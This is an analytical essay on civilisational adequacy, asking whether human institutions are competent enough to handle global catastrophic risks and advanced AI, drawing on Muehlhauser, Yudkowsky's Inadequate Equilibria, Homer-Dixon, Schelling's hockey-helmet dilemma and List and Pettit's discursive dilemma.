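# Civilisational adequacy: are human institutions competent enough to handle global catastrophic risks before advanced AI arrives?

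## The question and where it comes from

Civilisational adequacy is the question of whether humanity's institutions, taken together, are good enough for the problems they face, especially the few that could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects. An institution here is any lasting body or set of rules through which people decide and act together, such as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have pressed the question hardest, because they expect AI to be an unusually difficult test and think it may come soon.

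Luke Muehlhauser posed the question in an October 2014 post, *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*. At the time he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on keeping very capable AI under control. The post begins with a meeting where influential people from science, technology, finance and politics were trading big ideas for improving the world. One of them suggested that countries copy each other's best practices. For example, if a country gets more organ donors by presuming consent and letting people opt out, other countries should do the same. Everyone found the idea dull because nobody disputed it, yet everyone agreed that it would never become standard practice. At a similar meeting later, Muehlhauser asked some economists how to get policymakers to adopt solutions from a first-year economics course, and they laughed and said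 they probably couldn't.

"This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs," Muehlhauser concluded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the older name for advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including AI research. A system that could design and train its own successor without human help would qualify. Muehlhauser compared letting this century's humans handle self-improving AGI to putting a two-year-old in the driver's seat of a mechanical digger. He also did not expect anyone to hold back for long, because whoever built advanced AI would gain an enormous lead over rivals. Even if the first few teams were careful, he thought, less careful ones would find it easier to follow as time passed.

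A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered pathogen, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A commenter on *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, Roko's earlier post on the forum LessWrong, observed that a nuclear war could kill billions and set humanity back ten thousand years without being existential, because people would eventually recover. The distinction matters because institutions can learn from a disaster only if people survive it.

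### Is organ donation a good example?

Muehlhauser several times cited organ donation as something "our civilization can't even manage". The record is better than he suggested in one respect and more awkward in another.

*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) lists 39 countries that had switched to presumed consent by the end of 2019. Of these, 24 had switched before 1995, about two decades before Muehlhauser wrote. An article in The Conversation adds Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the European countries that have changed their laws in recent years. These countries are still a minority of the world's states, and Germany and the United States were only considering the change when the 2024 paper was published, but a good many more countries have copied the policy than the anecdote suggests.

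It is also unclear how well opt-out laws work. Much of their reputation comes from a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries, in which 98% of people counted as consenting under opt-out laws and about 15% under opt-in laws. But consent doesn't always lead to a transplant. Hospitals need trained staff and a network to coordinate them, and doctors in many countries still ask the family. Dallacker and colleagues therefore tracked deceased donations in the five countries with usable records from before and after the switch to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, too small to distinguish from no effect.

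Researchers disagree about how much opt-out laws increase organ donation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviewed experiments and comparisons between countries and over time. It found more donation and more transplants under opt-out laws, but called them one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier studies over time did not account for donation rates that were already rising. Schulze Spuentrup (2023), using an artificial comparison country built from several real ones, concluded that opt-out laws reduce the organ shortage considerably but do not end it. The University of Hamburg (2025) reported a comparison of data from 24 countries, which found that switching to an opt-out law would not necessarily bring more organs.

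So the example is weaker than Muehlhauser took it to be. He complained that societies know what works and fail to do it, but here they may not have known what worked, which is a different kind of incompetence. If Dallacker and colleagues are right, the measures that raise donation are healthcare funding, public campaigns and patient work with grieving relatives, all of which cost far more than changing a default. A government that holds back from an expensive measure is not obviously foolish, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later included cost in his proposed definition of adequacy.

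### Difficulty and competence

Muehlhauser declined to argue the case, from organ donation or anything else. He wrote that settling it would take a book, if it could be settled at all. He instead asked how one might study the question, and split it into two parts: how hard it is to control advanced AI, and whether society will be competent enough to handle a problem of that kind when it arrives. The second part depends on society's competence at that time, which could be higher or lower than it is now.

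He sketched two reasons why controlling advanced AI might be difficult. First, some of the problems are new, because nobody has a track record of controlling something more generally capable than themselves. He compared this to chimpanzees trying to get humans to reliably do what chimpanzees want. Second, there may be few chances to practise. People usually get something right after dozens or hundreds of failures, but with advanced AI the situation might become irreversible after a handful of attempts, particularly if progress speeds up just as the new problems appear.

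His remaining worry was competition, which he explained with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players almost never wear helmets when the choice is theirs, although almost all of them would vote in secret for a rule that made helmets compulsory. A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better, but once everyone goes without one, nobody has an advantage and more players get hurt. This is a coordination problem, in which each party's best separate choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. In the same way, AI developers who each skip safety precautions to gain an edge end up in a race that none of them would have chosen.

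He had no comparable sketch for competence. He said his pessimism rested on a broad judgement rather than a single argument or simple trend. He compared it to guessing whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first, which draws on spending, incentives, politics, expert opinion and some particular facts. He listed three areas of research that might help: why countries solve some cross-border problems and leave others alone, how accidents happen in complex systems, and when experts judge well. MIRI had also begun to look for historical cases that resemble the arrival of advanced AI.

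He also warned that neither difficulty nor competence is a single quantity. A problem can be technically easy but politically hopeless, or the reverse. Different parts of society are good at different things, and some are improving while others decline. He noted that the civilisation he thought unfit for advanced AI was very good at making smartphones. Strength in one area therefore need not make up for weakness in another. A perfect method for controlling AI would be of little use if developers racing each other left it out, and even if every government kept a treaty on AI, it would achieve little unless someone had found a method for it to require.

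Muehlhauser's verdict is hard to test because he deliberately did not say which failing made society unfit, though it may well be an honest judgement built from many parts. He borrowed it from David Victor, a professor of international relations, who had said that the measures needed to hold global warming to two degrees were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". Muehlhauser himself raised the best counterexample. In 1950 a sensible observer might have predicted that humanity was not competent enough to avoid all-out nuclear war for fifty years, yet humanity did avoid it, if only barely. Perhaps competence rises sharply when people gain a new power that requires it. A fuller argument for hope along these lines is that leaders will see advanced AI coming and want to survive it. Muehlhauser replied only that he preferred to take the world at face value, and that a good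 outcome from AI looked much harder to achieve than things people routinely fail at.

### Older versions of the idea

The vocabulary is older than the worry about AI. In *Civilizational Incompetence*, the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1993) used the phrase to explain why Eastern and Central Europe had run into trouble after the fall of communism. He attributed the trouble to habits people had carried over from the old system, and sorted these habits into four cultures: enterprise, citizenship, public discussion and everyday life. Muehlhauser put the paper on his reading list.

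Sztompka meant everyday skills and attitudes, such as punctuality, behaviour on the road, computer literacy and a healthy suspicion of advertising, which are among his examples in *The Ambivalence of Social Change in Post-Communist Societies* (2008). Within about a year, Poland had built new institutions, including parties, a parliament, a constitutional court, banks and a stock exchange. But people lacked the skills and values that these institutions relied on, and had learned the opposite ones. Sztompka cites the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who wrote in 1990 that politics and law can change in months and the economy in years, but that what people value and take for granted takes decades or generations to change.

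Only a few people, mostly those least affected by the old system, already had what Sztompka (2000), in *The Ambivalence of Social Change*, calls "civilizational competence". He expected others to acquire it as the new institutions trained the people inside them, these better-prepared elites spread their habits, and a new generation grew up. This largely happened, and by 2004 Poland was in the European Union.

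That is encouraging, but Poland could copy the working democracies and markets next door and learn from people who knew how to run them. Humanity as a whole has no neighbour that has already been through the arrival of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, by comparing humans facing a sudden, steep rise in machine intelligence to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no "grown-up in sight". The many triggers pose the same problem the hockey players faced. Muehlhauser noticed, however, that the book has much more on why AI is hard to control than on whether humanity is likely to succeed in controlling it.

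Roko's post had started with society rather than AI. It listed many possible catastrophes, including nuclear war, engineered disease and badly programmed superintelligence, and pointed out that no official body was responsible for protecting humanity's long-term survival. In past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, individuals had improvised at the last minute. The post argued that complex systems without good means of self-preservation tend to perish, as most past civilisations had. The commenters were not persuaded. One objected that a list of dangers doesn't show that disaster is likely or that anything could be done about it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. The objection is fair, and it applies to a good deal of later writing on the subject.

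By 2026, people building advanced AI were also raising the question. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called it "deeply unclear" whether society's systems have the maturity for the power they are about to receive. He meant AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and he thought it could be one or two years away. Unlike Muehlhauser, he rated humanity's odds as good, provided that people act decisively and carefully. His company's business depends on going ahead, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some caution, though it hardly explains why he would raise the doubt.

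### What "before" means

The question of whether institutions will be competent enough before advanced AI arrives can mean two things. One is whether they can deal with the other great risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, before then. The other is whether they can become competent enough to handle AI itself. People confuse these meanings, which can lead to opposite advice about how fast to develop AI.

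Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, as the risk of nuclear war grows with each year that nuclear arsenals exist. A step risk is run once, in making a transition, and his main example is the creation of advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the other dangers together carry a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Waiting ten years for AI then adds about two percentage points of risk. The wait still reduces the total risk if society uses the decade to lower the danger of the transition from 10% to 7%, but it only adds risk if society learns nothing in that time. If advanced AI would help to prevent pandemics and wars, people who care mainly about those dangers have a reason to want it sooner.

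*Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judges the state risks low compared with the step risk, and so is wary of anything that speeds up AI. The guide also reports a doubt about this judgement. No one has seen signs of an alien civilisation, which suggests that something stops most civilisations from spreading through space. It might be a danger unrelated to AI that humanity has yet to meet. There is also a moral disagreement. The case for speed is stronger if what matters is the good of people alive today, many of whom will die this century unless technology saves them.

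Most of the recent proposals concern readiness for AI itself. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, has the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026). In the same year, staff of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the statement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes how far the world was from such restraint in June of that year,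 with a handful of companies in one race, two superpowers in another, and only money and physics limiting either.

The two meanings are connected because most of the evidence about how institutions will deal with AI comes from how they have dealt with other risks, such as climate change and pandemics. Even someone who cares only about AI therefore has reason to study the other risks.

### Why the answer matters

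Muehlhauser asked the question to help decide where to put effort. If society is badly suited to handling advanced AI, it should start earlier and spend more on that problem than on problems it handles well. If it is on course to deal with AI as it dealt with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, other work may be more urgent. He thought some extra research on AI control was probably worthwhile either way, since by his count fewer than five people in the world were then doing his institute's kind of work full time.

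The answer also affects which efforts make sense. The less people trust institutions, the more they will want advanced AI delayed, but they should also doubt that those institutions can deliver a delay. Two rival powers would need much of the competence that pessimists think is missing to agree on one and verify it. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, is aware of this problem, but told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

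## What it means for a civilisation to be adequate

Muehlhauser asked whether society would be competent enough but did not say how anyone could tell. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more exact standard in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when an outsider can expect to do better than established experts. He extended the economist's idea of an efficient market to things that nobody buys or sells.

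### From efficient prices to adequate institutions

A price is efficient, relative to you, when you cannot predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not changing. It is more likely to rise than to fall, but the average change is zero, so you cannot expect to profit from buying it. An efficient price may still turn out to be badly wrong, but you could not have predicted the error, though somebody with inside information perhaps could.

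Yudkowsky thinks pricing large companies' shares is what human civilisation does best, at least over a few months. Thousands of clever people look for mispriced shares, and whoever finds one makes money by trading on the mistake, which also corrects the price.

Investors can't sell houses short, as they can shares, by borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. Yudkowsky imagines a town, Boomville, where 10,000 houses come up for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 professional investors expect the local oil business to collapse and take house prices down with it. Short selling would push prices down at once, but without it the investors can only stay away while the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. Prices end up too high, and the investors can't profit from knowing it. Yudkowsky calls such a market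 inexploitable. The error runs in only one direction, because any investor could buy a house that was obviously too cheap.

For Yudkowsky, adequacy is about whether people have taken the obvious, cheap opportunities to do something worthwhile. His example is seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, had failed for his wife, but winter sunshine in Chile had worked. Yudkowsky reasoned that she might need more light, and spent about $600 on 130 bulbs for their home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

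If this worked, he might have expected doctors to be recommending it already, since the market looks large. By his rough estimate, about 3% of Americans have a severe form that lightboxes do not relieve, and treating them this way might cost $1,000 each. He searched online for a couple of hours, bought a used academic book for $6, and found no record of anyone trying it, though he would not have bet much against some researcher having done so. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence, and he said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But for the example to hold, it only has to be plausible that no one in medicine had tried a cheap and fairly obvious experiment.

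By his definition, a part of society is "adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000" if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save more lives than that for less money. That is a price of $10 a life. A society could pass at $10 and fail at $1,000, since there may be plenty of untaken opportunities that cost a few hundred dollars a life. A claim that a civilisation is inadequate is therefore incomplete unless it names a good and a price.

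### Why one altruist may not be enough

Yudkowsky uses a simplified picture of academic research to explain how easy gains can go untaken. In this picture, a project goes ahead only if a researcher wants to do it and a grantmaker wants to fund it. Researchers want other people's papers to cite their work. Enough researchers are looking for citations that somebody will take any visible chance to earn two per day of work, such as 80 citations for 40 days.

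Suppose at first that the grantmakers are purely altruistic and will fund anything that produces at least one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), roughly a year of life in good health, for every $100. A project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar is 100,000 times better than they require. But if it would produce hardly any citations, no researcher applies to do it, so it doesn't get done.

This fault is easy to repair. A single researcher who cares more about QALYs than citations will find funding available and do the project. A second can take the next best project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and the field improves with each researcher who joins.

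Yudkowsky then supposes that grantmakers want prestige, which he measures in Hawkings. Some grantmaker will always pay $50,000 to be associated with the physicist Stephen Hawking, which works out at 20 millionths of a Hawking per dollar. A project might produce 100 QALYs per dollar but bring neither citations nor prestige. An altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher, so the project needs both people and they have to find each other. Yudkowsky concludes that individuals can seldom repair a system with two such faults, unless they are billionaires.

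Yudkowsky gives three causes of failure: decision-makers who gain nothing by doing better, knowledge that cannot reach the people who need it, and systems that are broken in several places. None of these requires anyone to be stupid or lazy. The researchers in his model work hard, and they compete so fiercely for grants and journal space that a newcomer with a better idea struggles to get either. Yudkowsky thinks American science had more slack just after the Second World War, when money was arriving faster than universities could train people to spend it.

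The model explains how neglect can last, but not how common it is. Yudkowsky borrowed the assumption about prestige from the economist Robin Hanson for the sake of argument, then wrote as though it described real funders. Real funders have mixed motives, and some exist to look for good projects that others have missed. Yudkowsky also admitted that researchers and grantmakers find each other far less reliably than buyers and sellers of shares do. Some good projects will therefore go undone even where both sides would have wanted them.

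### Adequate at a price, or sufficient for a problem?

Muehlhauser asked instead whether society will be ready for advanced AI in time. A society is sufficient for a problem if it can solve the problem when it arrives, however wastefully. Adequacy depends on how efficiently a society uses its resources, so a society can be adequate without being sufficient, or the reverse.

American hospitals show how an institution can be sufficient without being adequate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), a mostly admiring review of Yudkowsky's book, quotes his figures on infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year and infected another 200,000, who cost about $50,000 each to treat. A five-item checklist that included handwashing cut the infections by at least half. If the figures are right, hospitals could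 have saved some 30,000 lives and billions of dollars a year, so they were inadequate whatever price one puts on a life. Many hospitals eventually adopted such precautions, and infections had fallen by 43% nationally when Yudkowsky checked in 2015. Throughout those years, hospitals still set bones and delivered babies well enough for the country to get by.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious case. In a footnote to his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that humanity had not exactly handled them "wisely", but wisely enough to avoid a global catastrophe so far. The "so far" matters because a society has to be adequate to this problem every year.

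The opposite case is a town with good engineers and a council that listens to them. It has built every flood defence worth its cost, so it is adequate by the standard of what can be done at a reasonable price. It would still be flooded if the water rose higher than any wall it could afford.

Survival depends on sufficiency, and evidence of inadequacy bears on sufficiency in two ways. A society that neglects easy tasks will probably struggle with difficult ones, which is why Muehlhauser brought up organ donation. But a society with many cheap improvements left to make could also become much more competent without spending much, if it found a way to make them, whereas the town in the example had none left.

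### The ingenuity gap

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon had worked out a version of sufficiency two decades before either of them. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), he asked whether poor countries could adapt to shortages of farmland, water, forests and fish. By ingenuity he meant ideas that people apply to practical problems, whether or not they are new. These can be technical, such as a crop variety that tolerates dry soil, or social, such as an arrangement for moving food to regions where the harvest has failed. He argued that social ingenuity has to come first, because inventors depend on markets, research bodies and competent governments.

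A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs more ingenuity than it supplies. Homer-Dixon defined the requirement as the least ingenuity that would keep people as satisfied overall as they were before the shortage. The supply is the ingenuity the society delivers, which includes putting ideas into practice as well as thinking of them. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), he said the gap opens when the requirement rises faster than the supply.

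The requirement can rise steeply because one shortage can cause other problems. A country that loses its forests runs short of wood, its soil erodes, and its rivers become less regular. Silt then fills the reservoirs and may smother the coral reefs that local fishermen depend on. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. The requirement also depends on how far ahead people look. Fishermen can live off the existing stock for some years with hardly any new ideas, but to keep fishing indefinitely, they have to learn now to catch no more than the sea replaces.

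Optimists reply that shortages produce their own solutions, because scarce goods become expensive and high prices reward whoever finds a substitute. Homer-Dixon accepted that this often happens, and that people who feared they were living on the edge of chaos have usually managed well in the end. But he listed four things that can limit the supply of solutions: markets that misprice resources, shortage of capital, the limits of science, and what he called social friction. Social friction arises when small, well-organised groups respond to a shortage by protecting what they have, which blocks the reforms that would relieve it. The shortage then increases the need for solutions while reducing their supply. This is not inevitable, and he cited a study of Java in which villagers shared the burden of scarce farmland.

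He also allowed for something like the drowned town. He wrote that even under very good management, physical, biological and social laws may make it impossible to compensate fully for a shortage. Yudkowsky's definition does not cover this kind of failure, since nobody has passed up an easy gain.

The weak point of Homer-Dixon's argument is that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, and he called the argument illustrative. He also counted ideas without regard to their quality, so on his definition a government could narrow the gap by trying many bad ones. Homer-Dixon (2000), a book of the same name, extended the argument from natural resources to the growing complexity and pace of events in general. In *Giving us an earthly chance*, the Times Higher Education reviewer admired the book but found that a tight definition of ingenuity "proves elusive".

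Homer-Dixon's benchmark would also have to change for global catastrophic risks. Constant satisfaction is a reasonable goal when the danger is more expensive food, but for an engineered pandemic the goal would be to keep the chance of disaster low. The delays he warned of between the need for ingenuity and its arrival would then matter more. A country that reforms its fisheries ten years late loses ten years of good catches, but if a vaccine arrives after a sufficiently deadly pandemic, there might be few people left to use it.

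### The Bank of Japan dispute

Yudkowsky opened his book with the example of Japan's central bank, which he admitted was cherry-picked. From reading economics blogs, above all Scott Sumner's, he had concluded that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. When a careful friend asked how he could claim to know better than the Bank's economists, Yudkowsky answered that investors who saw the mistake could not correct it, because only the Bank controlled the money supply. He added that the Bank's governors had little incentive to correct it, since they received no bonus when the economy did well.

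In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this as confirmation.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked Japan's official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, or much effect on unemployment. The Bank of Japan had promised 2% inflation, but prices showed no substantial, lasting rise until at least 2022. Barnett concluded that the book's evidence of a huge and obvious mistake did not hold up, though he did not think the Bank had been wrong to print more money.

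Readers had raised similar doubts when the chapter first appeared online. One pointed out that output per working-age adult in Japan grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far behind 2.0% in the United States, and that Japanese unemployment never went above 5.6%. Japan's population was also ageing in a way few countries had experienced, so the Bank had little history to learn from.

Sumner replied to Barnett that he believed the new policy had raised real GDP, and pointed to the jump in Japanese share prices and to unemployment well below its level in the previous boom. He argued that a steady growth rate was a sign of improvement, because growth in the working-age population was slowing sharply. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. But "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive to him, and he noted that creating money does not change how much a country produces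 in the long run. Barnett roughly agreed with all this, and thought a modest benefit was plausible.

Japan's economy was worth about $5 trillion a year in 2013. If bad policy slowed its growth by one percentage point, the first year's loss would be roughly $50 billion. The cumulative loss would pass $2 trillion only if the slower growth lasted most of a decade and the economy never caught up. No effect that large appears when the policy changes, although it ought to be visible.

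Other readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that inflation barely rose, so the Bank had never really tried what he recommended. If so, his theory went untested, and he was wrong to present it as confirmed. Another defence is that the example only illustrates an argument about incentives, which stands without it. Barnett largely accepts this and still agrees with most of the book. He thinks the error counts against the narrower claim that a well-read amateur can pick the right blogger in an expert dispute and be confident about it. This seems right, since Yudkowsky misread the results even though he may have picked a good economist.

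The example also fits his own definition poorly, because adequacy concerns obvious gains and economists disagreed about how much looser money would help Japan. Organ donation has the same problem. The infection checklist is a stronger example than either, because the benefit was large and hospitals could measure it.

### Can one find inadequacy anywhere?

If two well-known examples turn out to be doubtful, a sceptic may suspect that people who look for inadequacy will always find some. Yudkowsky shared this worry, and wrote that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate. He called "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" a bad rule, noting that many people who call hedge fund managers stupid still can't double their own money by trading shares.

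His remedy was to make predictions and bet on them. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, which their theories predicted, because he had read attacks on modern physics and suspected the field was unsound. They found it, and he raised his opinion of physicists. A reader of the book suggested a similar check using military history. Early accounts are full of blunders that later historians explain away, though some turn out to be real.

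It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that existing institutions are as good as they can be. Slate Star Codex gives the example of arguing that public transport in American cities can't be really bad, because some entrepreneur would have become rich by building something better. The same reasoning would prove that nothing is wrong with healthcare or science. Yudkowsky's categories are useful because they direct attention to who could fix the problem and what they would gain. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has often disagreed with Yudkowsky, likewise calls the book's insights into how bureaucracies fail "gold".

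Slate Star Codex was less convinced by the advice on when to trust oneself. To overrule an institution, you must judge that it is the kind that fails, and that judgement could be mistaken in the same way as your original opinion. Yudkowsky sensibly recommends thinking mostly about the subject itself and only sometimes about who is reliable, but a confident person with badly mistaken views could follow that advice too.

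Another reader objects to the definition. Any murder could have been prevented for free if the murderer had done something else. Nobody concludes from one murder that civilisation is inadequate, because preventing all murders would take enormous amounts of policing and surveillance. So an estimate of the resources an improvement requires has to include the effort of getting people to make it. Yudkowsky's definition is unclear about this. He counts what a large group of people could achieve if they chose to, and in his research model the valuable project looks almost free because he leaves out the effort of changing what researchers and funders want. For a risk that many governments have to deal with together, that effort could be most of the work required.

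## Why capable people can produce failing institutions

Getting several governments to act sensibly together is hard, even when clever and well-meaning people run all of them. The governments may lack collective rationality, which is the degree to which a group's beliefs fit the evidence and its actions serve the interests its members share.

A group of brilliant people can have very little collective rationality, like the researchers in Yudkowsky's model who all chase citations and leave the most valuable project undone. Collective rationality also differs from state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, because a capable government can carry out a foolish policy effectively. Technical power likewise makes any choice more consequential, including a bad one. Collective rationality doesn't require good values either. A pirate crew that picks its targets well and shares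 the loot by rules its members accept has plenty of it.

### Six places to go wrong

To deal with a danger, people have to notice it, judge how serious it is, decide what to do, do it, coordinate with others where they can't succeed alone, and correct their mistakes. In his book, Yudkowsky describes a case from American hospitals in which all six steps failed.

Some newborn babies cannot absorb food through the gut, so hospitals feed them through a vein. From 1961 the fat in this feed came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. Yudkowsky quotes a trial in which doctors gave fish oil to 42 babies whose livers were already damaged. Three died and one needed a liver transplant. Among 49 babies on soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. The combined rate of deaths and transplants was 9% with fish oil and 37% with soybean oil, although the two groups were small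 and may have differed in other ways.

Most hospitals published no figures on patient outcomes, which made it hard to notice that the feed was causing the harm. A few dozen small studies eventually suggested that it was, but nobody ran the large trial that doctors needed to be confident. When the only approved American supplier of the fat left the market, regulators took two years to let hospitals import feed from Europe. For much of that time patients got no fat at all, which is even more dangerous. By 2016 doctors could obtain fish oil with an emergency permit, but only those who had heard of the problem would do so.

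Scientists might have done the large trial sooner if their profession rewarded confirming a result as well as discovering one. But changing that would have required journals, universities and researchers to coordinate. Without published patient outcomes, hospitals also had little information to help them correct their mistakes. Anaesthetists, by contrast, started tracking their outcomes, adopted some simple monitoring standards and, by Yudkowsky's figure, cut deaths a hundredfold.

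Yudkowsky tells the story from the reformers' side. A regulator who approves new treatments on evidence from 91 babies will sometimes approve a harmful one. American regulators did correct the mistake, but very late, when they licensed a fish-oil feed for babies like these in 2018.

### Yudkowsky's three causes

The first of Yudkowsky's three causes, decision-makers who gain nothing by doing better, helps to explain why nobody ran a large trial of infant feed. Such a trial is expensive, and most of the credit would go to whoever first suggested that soybean oil was harmful, so the team that confirmed it and its funders would get little.

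The second cause is that knowledge cannot reach the people who need it, a problem economists illustrate with used cars. The seller knows that his car is sound and worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a dud offers only $8,000. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, so the cars left on the market are worse on average, and buyers lower their offers again. The same problem affects warnings. Someone who knows that a feed is killing babies sounds much like the many other people who are indignant about something. Insisting that this case matters doesn't help, because the others say the same about theirs.

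The third cause, a system broken in several places, also occurs outside research funding. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, does not let buyers and sellers rate each other. Even if everyone would prefer a rival site that did, buyers and sellers would stay away from it until the other group joined. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone is already making their best choice given what everyone else is choosing. Yudkowsky is most interested in cases where a better equilibrium exists and would be just as stable if people could move to it together. In a few cases they have done so, as when the entire editorial board of a scientific journal that charged very high prices for access resigned, started a new journal and took the field's authors along.

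Yudkowsky admitted that he would "play fast and loose" with these categories to make every failure fit. For example, he puts irrational bias under the second cause, because either nobody can detect an official's bias and so nobody can complain about it, or a critic can detect it but the official can't tell this critic from the five hundred other people who want to influence him. Categories this flexible can explain almost any failure afterwards, but they give little help in predicting which institution will fail next.

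### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. His teammate Don Awrey told *Newsweek* that it had been awful to see and that he would wear a helmet from now on, whatever anybody thought. Schelling (1973) repeats the story in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, and adds that Awrey did not wear one, as Boston's television viewers knew. Another player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't".

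To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a helmet's protection is worth 2 points to the player who wears it. Playing without a helmet against an opponent who wears one gives an edge worth 3 points, and the opponent loses 3 points. In each cell below, the first number is your score and the second is your opponent's.

| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent plays bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **You wear a helmet** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
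| **You play bareheaded** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If your opponent wears a helmet, you score 3 without one and 2 with one. If he plays bareheaded, you score 0 without one and −1 with one. You do better bareheaded in both cases, and so does he, so you both end up with 0 when you could both have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Schelling defines by four conditions. Each player has one choice that is better for him whatever the other does. Each also has a fixed preference about what the other does. The choice he prefers for himself is the opposite of the one he prefers for the other. And both would be better off if both gave up their preferred choice. The players would vote for a rule that makes helmets compulsory because it leaves only the outcome where both score 2.

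The trap exists only because the edge is worth more than the protection. If the edge were worth only 1 point, both players would do better with a helmet whatever the other did, and the league would need no rule. In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser calls such traps positional externalities, the economist Robert Frank's term, because the payoff depends on how well you play relative to your opponent. An arms race has the same structure, since each side spends heavily on missiles and neither gets ahead.

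Many of the players believed that a helmet would make them play worse, which fits the table. Others feared ridicule, which doesn't fit, because it would disappear once everybody wore a helmet. Their situation is more like the one on Craigslist, where the hard part is getting everyone to move at once. The difference matters for any agreement, because if ridicule is the obstacle, the league could drop its rule after a few seasons and the players would keep their helmets on, but if the obstacle is the advantage of playing without one, some of them would soon take their helmets off.

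With many players, the outcome also depends on how many have to restrain themselves before they benefit from doing so. Schelling calls this number *k*. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost, and can put up with others who use the light for free. But whalers who agree to limit their catch may gain nothing if enough outsiders hunt without limits, however many whalers keep to the agreement. A treaty among most countries could therefore work well for one problem and fail for another.

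### A group that contradicts itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a failure that can occur even when everyone is honest and reasonable and wants the same thing. For example, suppose three ministers have to decide whether to close the border against a new virus. They agree that they should close it if, and only if, the virus spreads easily between people and closing the border would slow it down.

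| | Does it spread easily? | Would closing slow it? | Close the border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Minister B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Minister C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's views are consistent. But two of the three believe that the virus spreads easily, two believe that closing the border would slow it, and two vote against closing it. As a group, they accept both reasons for closing the border but vote to keep it open. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

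The ministers could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, but then they would close the border even though two of the three oppose it. If they voted only on the closure, the border would stay open, but they would have no agreed reason for the decision, so nobody could tell what new evidence should change it. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore decides whether the border closes. Voting on the reasons may also tempt Minister B, who thinks closing would be useless, to lie, because he can keep the border open by pretending to believe that the virus doesn't spread easily.

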